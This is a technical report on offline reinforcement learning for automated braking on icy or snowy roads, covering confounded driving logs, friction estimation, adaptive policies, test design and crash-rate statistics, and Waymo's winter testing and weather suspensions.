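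The smallest gap between the car and the edge of its lane is a better measure here, because it includes the moment of failure. It averaged 0.18 m for the informed controller and −0.07 and −0.14 m for the others. A negative value means the car crossed the edge. Anyone comparing policies on slippery roads should check whether scoring stops when a car crashes.

In another test, where the vehicle ahead braked hard to a stop on a snowy road at night, recognising snow was not enough by itself. An earlier system also used a vision-language model to choose its speed and following distance, but had no model of tyre grip. It completed 9 of 18 runs, while Yang and colleagues' controller completed all 18. Their controller also completed all 18 when it adapted only to friction, but only 9 when it adapted only to visibility.

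These results depend on the model identifying the surface correctly from camera images and on the table's friction values being accurate. Training on pictures from CARLA raised the model's accuracy from 84.5% to 99.4%. Real snow and wet roads vary more than simulated ones, but the test pictures came from the same simulator, with snow drawn over the road, and the researchers had matched the table's friction values to those in the simulation.

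The system also has no category for ice. Clear ice on asphalt can look wet or even dry, and the system would then assume a μ of 0.4 or 0.8.

A camera and a brake tap work well together because they tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera recognises 95% of slippery roads and wrongly flags 5% of dry ones. In the colder town, a road that looks dry to the camera still has a 3.4% chance of being slippery, so the car should brake early. If a 4 m/s² tap then gives a reading of 4.1, the chance falls to about 0.2% and the car can brake late.

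### Learning to adapt

A learned policy can also use recent driving without estimating μ explicitly. Nakhaei, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Residual Learning and Context Encoding for Adaptive Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, add this ability to a policy that has already learned from logs. They leave the old policy unchanged and train two new parts:

- A *context encoder* turns the last ten states and actions into eight numbers. It learns to make these numbers useful for predicting how the robot will move, and to keep them similar throughout a run.
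- A second policy receives the current state, the old policy's action and the eight numbers, and proposes an action of its own. The robot carries out a mixture of 75% old policy and 25% new.

The encoder resembles the student in teacher-student training, but it learns by predicting motion and never needs the true value of the hidden factor. The method still needs online practice, which in the experiments meant 250,000 steps with simulated robots whose mass and joint damping changed from run to run.

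Memory helped in some tasks but not in others. On mediocre logs from the half-cheetah, the method with memory scored 92.9, while a method that kept learning online without memory scored 83.4. On mediocre logs from the hopper, the method without memory did better, scoring 102.6 to the other's 94.7. The researchers suspect that it had found one forceful way of jumping that worked for every body mass. They then tried balancing a pendulum, where extra force cannot compensate for a change of mass, and the method with memory scored 100 to the other's 73.

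Braking is more like the hopper, because early braking works on both surfaces and knowing the surface adds at most about two points. Approaching a bend is more like the pendulum if the car has to keep up with traffic, because the right speed then depends on the grip.

Two details would cause trouble in a car. The old policy acts alone for the first ten steps, which at ten steps a second means 20 m of driving. After that, the new policy still has little influence. Suppose full braking means 7.8 m/s², the old policy starts braking only 35 m from the obstacle, and the new one correctly calls for full braking at 80 m on the slippery road. The mixture gives only a quarter of full braking until the car is 35 m away, and the car hits the obstacle at about 15 km/h. A designer could give the new policy more influence, but its mistakes would then have more effect too, especially early in training.

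The encoder also learns only from what the car happens to do, and the policy is not trained to test how slippery the road is. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training from logs should prepare a policy to run such tests. They want policies that remember what has happened since deployment, try uncertain actions when the information is worth having, and correct themselves afterwards.

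One way to get this is to keep a belief over all the environments that fit the logs:

P(M | D, h) ∝ P(M | D) · P(h | M, D),

where M is a possible environment, D the log and h what has happened since the car set off. The brake tap is a small example of the approach. In the colder town, one tap raises the average score from 8 to about 8.2, so a policy of this kind would tap if doing so cost less than 0.2 points.

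The starting belief P(M | D) still comes from the log. In Ni and colleagues' formulation, the logging driver's actions depend only on the recorded history, but a driver who can see ice also responds to the ice. With our braking log, a learner that made this assumption would start from a 0.6% chance of a slippery road instead of 10%.

Evidence gathered on the road corrects only part of that mistake. With the 0.6% starting belief, a car that makes one tap brakes late unless the reading is below about 3.2. On roads where 10% of approaches are slippery, it averages 6.5 points, compared with −1 without the tap, but it still crashes on about 30% of slippery approaches. With the correct starting belief, the car would average 8.7 using the same tap, and a car that always braked early would average 8.

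Ni and colleagues argue their case without experiments, and they accept that some caution may still be necessary. Their proposed test sums rewards over several runs in the same environment, so a policy gets credit for learning. In driving, a policy could score higher on this test by risking a crash on its first stop, as in the simulator example with more than ten stops per trip. The test would also need a limit on crashes.

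Soni and colleagues take a different approach with Streetwise, which changes a policy's actions after release without retraining it. They train an ordinary offline policy and keep its value function Q(s,a). They also train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses short sequences from the logs and then reconstructs them. Sequences unlike those in the logs give a larger reconstruction error, ρ, and the method uses this to adjust the action:

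a′ = a + αρ∇_a Q(s,a).

The last factor is the direction in which a small change to the action raises the estimated value fastest, and α sets the size of the change. The action moves further in that direction when the recent sequence is less familiar.

Their main test was estimating how much network capacity a video call can use. They trained on records of Microsoft Teams calls, then made 30 emulated calls with each method under each of 11 sets of network conditions. In the best case, when data was lost at random, predicted video quality rose from 2.59 to 3.05 on a five-point scale. Several other gains were only 2% to 3%, but the adjusted policy never did noticeably worse than the original.

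Results were mixed for simulated robots moving through a fluid of changing thickness. The score rose from 2.6 to 14.8 on one set of half-cheetah logs but fell from 68.9 to 60.3 on expert hopper logs, though the hopper scores varied widely.

Soni and colleagues did not test Streetwise on driving, where a hidden factor like grip would expose a weakness in the method. Its value function comes from the log, and in the braking example late braking has a higher value than early braking. If an icy road produced unfamiliar sequences, Streetwise would push the car further towards braking late. If the car was cruising gently, the sequences would look familiar and Streetwise would do nothing. The method makes sense only where the values learned from the log still rank better actions higher, as they apparently did for most of the video calls.

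### Ice patches and the case for slowing down first

So far the surface has stayed the same between the test and the stop. On a real road, a shaded corner or a bridge can be icy when the road before it is dry, and a brake tap on the dry part gives no information about the ice.

A car should therefore trust old evidence less as it drives on. Suppose there is a 1% chance in every 100 m that a dry road turns slippery. After two readings of 4.1 in the colder town, the probability of a slippery road is 0.3%, but 150 m later, which takes 7.5 seconds at 20 m/s, it is back above 1.8%. The estimate from a tap at one junction would usually be out of date by the next junction.

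Faster estimation does not solve this. If the car reaches the ice just as it starts to brake, 35 m from the obstacle, it would need 68 m to stop even if it recognised the surface instantly. The car can still stop in time if no more than about 15 m of those 35 m is icy and the rest is dry.

The two-layer controller coped with sudden changes on its circuit, including a drop in μ from 0.8 to 0.4. Its grip estimate fell sharply after each drop, and the car stayed in its lane. But the car had room to recover, since it could run slightly wide in a 4.5 m lane and still correct its path. A car usually can't recover if it starts braking too late for an obstacle.

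A camera gives more warning if the ice or snow is visible. The vision-language model in VLM-CASE classifies an image every two seconds and takes about 1.2 seconds each time, so a change in the view can take 3.2 seconds to affect the controller. At 20 m/s, the car covers 64 m in that time. To start braking 80 m before an obstacle, it would have to detect the slippery surface from about 144 m away.

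If the car can neither test the road ahead nor recognise its surface from a distance, it can still slow down. At 52 km/h instead of 72, it can stop within 35 m even at μ = 0.3, so a wrong guess about the surface no longer causes a crash. The lower speed adds about 20 seconds to each kilometre, which is a small delay if the car slows only for a few bridges on a cold morning. It can choose those bridges from the map and the air temperature, without estimating μ.

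Driving cautiously adds more travel time when the whole route might be icy, and the safe speed depends on the worst surface the designer allows for. At μ = 0.1, the car can drive no faster than 30 km/h if it has to stop within 35 m. Below some level of grip, it makes more sense for the operator to keep the car off the road until conditions improve.

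## Testing before release and setting limits on use

An operator who plans to keep a car off the road when grip is too low has to know the lowest grip its driving policy can handle safely. The operator can't determine this from the logs, so someone has to test the policy on slippery surfaces, first in a simulator and then on a closed track.

### A test procedure

Developers often test a model on a random part of the log held out of training. A random fifth of our braking log would contain about 163 late stops, one of them a crash, so late braking would average about 9.3 points, the same wrong figure as in training. About a third of such samples would contain no late crash, and late braking would then average 10 points.

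Testers should instead hold out whole surface conditions, for example by training on dry and wet roads and testing on snow. Our log doesn't record the surface, so they would have to split it by date, road temperature or stretch of road. This at least keeps all the approaches from one icy morning together. Held-out logs still reflect what the logging driver could see, so in the remaining tests the policy itself drives on surfaces where the tester knows the friction coefficient, μ.

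Testers should then lower μ gradually, say from 1.0 to 0.1, and repeat the same approach many times at each value. From 20 m/s, late braking should begin to fail just below μ = 0.58 and early braking just below 0.255, so the steps should be smallest around those values. If a policy crashes when the car could physically have stopped, the policy is flawed. If it crashes only below 0.255, the car was going too fast for the road, and the operator has to lower its speed or suspend service.

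A car that estimates μ by tapping its brakes could pass every test in which μ stays constant and still crash when the road becomes more slippery. Suppose it taps the brakes on a dry surface, correctly estimates μ at 0.8, and brakes 35 m before the obstacle. If the last 25 m are slippery (μ = 0.3), it hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h. Testers should therefore also change μ during the run, both before and after braking starts.

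They should also give the left and right wheels different surfaces. With a friction coefficient of 0.8 under the left wheels and 0.3 under the right, the car can brake at no more than about 5.4 m/s². A tap at 4 m/s² would feel the same as a tap on a dry road, but a late stop would need 37 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 17 km/h. The left tyres also brake harder than the right, which turns the car to the left, and steering to correct this uses up grip. Brake engineers already run tests like these on anti-lock systems. *SceneFactory* can't run this test, because all the wheels in one of its worlds have the same friction.

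The tests so far would reveal a bad policy but not whether confounding caused the fault. To find out, testers can record several simulated drivers on the same roads, delete μ from each log, and train a new policy on each. The drivers differ only in how often they brake late on slippery roads. In our example, with 10% of approaches slippery and every driver braking late on 90% of dry ones, the logs would give these averages:

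| Late braking on slippery approaches | Average for late braking in the log | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (driver ignores the surface) | −1.0 | Early |
| 50% | 3.6 | Early |
| 15% | 8.0 | Either |
| 5% | 9.3 | Late |
| Never | 10.0 | Late |

The true value of late braking is −1 in every row, so a method that handles confounding should choose early braking throughout. An ordinary method chooses it only for drivers who don't respond much to ice. Testers can then vary the share of slippery roads separately to measure the effect of moving to a colder town.

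Each score also needs a comparison, and the natural one is the score of a policy that receives μ. In the worked example, the best possible averages were 9.8 points with μ and 8 without it. If the policy under test has no information about the surface and averages 7.9, more training would add almost nothing, but a grip sensor might raise the score. If it averages 3, the training has gone wrong. If the policy that receives μ crashes too, better grip estimates won't help at that speed.

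The test report should begin with how many runs the policy completed and how many ended in a crash, and give averages only after that. It needs both counts because a car that never moves also never crashes. Averages can hide failures. In VLM-CASE, the failing controllers kept closer to the lane centre on average because scoring stopped when they left the lane. An average score can also hide crashes when the penalty for them is too small. If the crash penalty were 10 points instead of 100, always braking late would average 8 points, the same as always braking early, despite crashing on one approach in ten.

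### What B4MRL and ODRL would miss

Two published benchmarks, both built mainly on simulated robots, cover parts of this procedure. Linial and colleagues call theirs B4MRL, and designed it for methods that learn from logs and an imperfect simulator together. It separates four problems:

| Problem | How B4MRL creates it | Braking equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator error | Doubles gravity or multiplies friction by 0.3 in the simulator | The simulated road has the wrong μ |
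| Partial observability and state discrepancy | Hides a variable or adds noise to the observations | The policy can't observe grip |
| Action discrepancy | Adds noise to actions in the simulator | The same pedal position brakes differently |
| Hidden confounding | Removes or blurs something in the log that the logging agent used | The driver saw the ice, but the log omits it |

B4MRL also includes logs from an agent that trained without the missing variable. These logs lack the same information as the confounded ones, but the agent's actions could not depend on it, so comparing the two should help to isolate confounding. When the running robot's logs lacked an important variable, three methods did slightly better on the logs without confounding: TD3-BC scored 50.4 against 46.1, IQL 48.1 against 46.5, and HyMOPO 37.1 against 35.2. But H2O and MOPO did much worse on them, scoring 14.1 against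 34.5 and 0.7 against 29.4. So there is no consistent sign that confounding did harm beyond the loss of the variable. However, the two agents had learned different ways of running, which could also have affected the scores. The simulated drivers in the table above avoid this problem because they behave identically on dry roads.

The B4MRL results are also a reason to test each source of data by itself. In one test, the simulator had the wrong friction and the logs included expert runs. H2O, which used both, scored 18.9, while an ordinary method scored 65.9 using the simulator alone and TD3-BC scored 84.3 using the logs alone. HyMOPO, which learns to correct the simulator's predictions, scored 99.2.

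B4MRL would not test how our braking policy handles the change from a mild town to a cold one, because the robot's real environment stays the same. The important hidden variable in these tests is the robot's vertical speed, which changes from moment to moment, whereas a road can stay icy for a whole trip. The robot's simulator is also more slippery than its real environment, but a car is in more danger when its simulator has too much grip. The scores are average rewards, which don't show how often the robot fell.

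*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for changed physics that supplied the friction tests Xia and colleagues used. The source and the target can each be a fixed log or a simulator to practise in. For each of four simulated robots, the benchmark multiplies friction or gravity by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5, restricts joints, or changes the size of body parts. These changes produce 80 tasks, and the benchmark also includes mazes and a robotic hand. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same friction levels.

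Lyu and colleagues found that no method was best in every setting, and that simply pooling the two sources of data often worked well. They also compared scores in the source and target environments on two tasks, and concluded that a policy's source score does not reliably predict its target score. This is a good reason not to treat a policy's results on dry roads as evidence of how it will perform on ice.

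If the baseline is a dry road with μ = 0.8, ODRL's friction levels would be 0.08, 0.4, 1.6 and 4. Only 0.4 would test the choice between early and late braking, because neither would work at 0.08 and ordinary road tyres don't reach 1.6 or 4.

Each ODRL friction task also has a single target surface. If that surface were slippery, a learner could find out from the target data that late braking fails, which it can't learn from our mixed log. ODRL's source logs for these robots come from the standard datasets without hidden confounding. A method could therefore do well on ODRL and still learn from our log to brake late every time.

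### How many crash-free runs are enough

If a policy crashes with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest crash rate that n crash-free runs leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The 18 successful runs of VLM-CASE's informed controller on snow rule out only failure rates above about 15%. If the three repeats of each situation always turn out the same, the runs count as only 6 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 39%.

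Testers need 164 late stops without a crash to show that the crash rate for late braking is below the break-even rate of 1.8%. They need 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. If one stop ends in a crash, showing a rate below 1% takes 473 stops instead of 299.

A good car can easily fail such a test. If its true crash rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a crash. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Testers who don't want to reject good cars can plan for more runs and allow a few crashes, but they have to fix the number of runs and the number of allowed crashes in advance, because adding runs until the result looks acceptable invalidates the confidence level.

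All 299 runs should also be on the slippery surface. If testers drive 299 ordinary approaches and 10% are slippery, they get only about 30 runs on ice, too few to rule out crash rates on ice below about 9.5%.

On a closed track at five minutes a run, 299 runs would take about 25 hours. But runs on the same patch of ice on the same morning tend to give similar results. A rough correction for this is

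n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per morning and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 300 runs spread over 30 mornings and a ρ of 0.2, the test is worth about 107 independent runs, and the limit is 2.8%, not 1%. Spreading the runs over more mornings would help more than adding runs to each.

Proving grounds can imitate ice by wetting smooth tiles, or use real ice in winter. Both surfaces change as cars polish them and the temperature varies, so testers have to keep measuring the friction, preferably with the tyres that the car will use. If a car takes 68 m to brake to a stop from 20 m/s, its tyres achieved an average friction coefficient (μ) of about 0.3.

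### Why total mileage is weak evidence about ice

Alaska News' *Self-driving cars are coming to Alaska to practice in the snow* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven more than 300 million fully autonomous miles, according to Alphabet. It also reports that Waymo's safety data, which run to June 2026, include no driving in snow.

Waymo said in October 2025 that it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions. If it drove 30,000 such miles without a crash, that would rule out only crash rates above about one per 10,000 miles. If the fleet crashed once every 100,000 miles on ordinary roads (an invented figure) and ten times as often on snow, the 30,000 snowy miles would add three crashes to the 3,000 from 300 million ordinary miles, too few to detect in the total.

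Waymo has also done much of its snow driving with a person at the wheel, ready to take over. A crash-free mile driven this way is weaker evidence of safety than one with nobody at the wheel, unless the tester counts every takeover that prevented a crash as a failure.

Comparisons with human drivers have the same limitation. CBT News' *Waymo preps autonomous taxis for Northeast winter conditions* links to a report on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, which found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less than human drivers. The study comes from outside the company, but its finding applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove.

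Suspending service in bad weather is sensible, but it makes this problem worse. An operator that parks its cars whenever ice is likely resembles the logging driver who brakes early on ice. Its driving record comes mostly from good roads, and its crash rate is low partly because it parks the cars. Anyone who used that record to justify driving through the next ice storm would make the same mistake as the learner that always brakes late.

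### How driverless fleets prepare for winter

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes tests on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, including tests of traction loss on ice. According to the company, its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. Cars also share information about conditions with the rest of the fleet in the city. A car that slips on an icy bridge could therefore alert others to ice that they could not detect in advance by tapping their brakes.

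The company claims to use these methods, which cover several steps of the procedure above. Its account gives no friction values, numbers of runs or failure rates, so readers can't tell how slippery a road the cars can handle.

Waymo tested its cars in varied conditions in the winter of 2025–26. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) describes company footage from six locations. In Philadelphia, where Waymo was testing with a driver aboard, the car drove along a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow. Conditions were harder in New York, Denver and Detroit. The footage shows that the cars can drive on snowy streets, but Waymo chose the clips, so they can't show how often the cars fail. In April 2026, Waymo tested its newest system in snow in Truckee, California, with a safety driver at the wheel, according to KUNR's *Self-driving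 cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification* (2026).

*Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026) reports that Denver had a warm, dry winter while Waymo was testing there. Waymo answered that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet, so data from snowier cities would carry over. That may be true, and a tester could check it by leaving all data from one snowy city out of training and measuring how well the software drives there. Waymo began public rides in Denver on 1 September 2026. *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) reports that the company has begun testing in Detroit without anyone at the wheel and that its employees will be the first passengers. According to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026), Tesla is also bringing robotaxis to the Detroit area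 that use only cameras as sensors, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

On 5 November 2026, Waymo announced closed-course tests and data collection in heavy snow in Alaska, without naming a city. The state's governor named Fairbanks, and *But can it swing through a coffee hut?* (Herbert, 2026) confirms that testing was under way there by 16 November. Snow stays on the ground in Fairbanks for about half the year, which makes it easier to repeat runs on many days. But ice is generally most slippery near its melting point, so tests in deep cold would not replace tests in freezing rain.

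Outside researchers have been cautious. Alaska News quotes Steven Waslander, who studies winter driving at the University of Toronto, as saying in February 2026 that no commercial driverless service operated in winter conditions or freezing rain, though he added that many winter conditions looked reasonably manageable. Frances Zhu of the Colorado School of Mines said that black ice is almost invisible even to advanced sensors. These expert opinions are consistent with the main difficulty in this report's braking example, but they are not measurements of Waymo's cars. Public evidence of how often driverless cars lose control on ice would be much more useful than expert opinion or company footage.

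### Operating limits and weather suspensions

An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the company designs it to operate. These can include the area, types of road, speeds and weather. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves this domain for deployment. In a letter to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo says that the department approved an expanded domain on 21 November 2025. Waymo asks the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan to go with it.

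A limit such as "no heavy snow" doesn't specify grip, because a road can be icy under a clear sky and a snowy road can have reasonable grip after salting. The operator needs to turn the results of the μ tests into speed limits. If the car can always detect an obstacle 80 m away and brake at once, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is √(2μg × 80), which is 78 km/h at μ = 0.3, 64 km/h at 0.2 and 45 km/h at 0.1. Real limits should be lower, to allow for delays and errors in the estimate of μ.

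The operator also needs a signal for when to suspend service, since nobody can measure μ on every street. Suppose the operator suspends service whenever the cold-road alarm from the earlier sections goes off, which happens on 80% of slippery approaches and 5% of dry ones. Out of 1,000 approaches, 100 of them slippery, the operator cancels 125. That leaves 875, of which 20 (2.3%) are slippery. Late braking would average about 7.5 points on the remaining approaches, compared with 8 for early braking. The suspension removes most of the danger, but the policy would still need to brake early.

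Before Atlanta's January 2026 ice storm, robotaxi companies gave only general plans. According to AJC's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026), Waymo had made no service changes by the Friday afternoon and said it would adjust its operations, while May Mobility, whose cars carried a standby operator, said it would suspend service if needed. Neither company named a temperature, amount of ice or grip reading that would trigger a suspension. Waymo gave a little more detail in a November 2026 statement reported by Alaska News, saying it plans to limit or pause service, possibly for hours or days, when the weather exceeds what it has validated.

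Such limits have been hard to apply during floods. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove onto flooded roads in Texas, and tightened its weather restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that a car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta after a software update. On 18 November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco only after cars had stopped in flooded streets, but the following week, after talks with the city, it paused before the storms arrived.

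Timing matters even more on ice than in standing water, because the first sign of trouble may be a car that can't stop. A forecast-based suspension should therefore start early enough for cars already carrying passengers to finish their trips. If the road freezes sooner than expected, those cars need a slower driving mode and somewhere safe to wait, and both should be tested before release. Stopping where they are could leave them on a bend or a bridge, with other cars sliding towards them.
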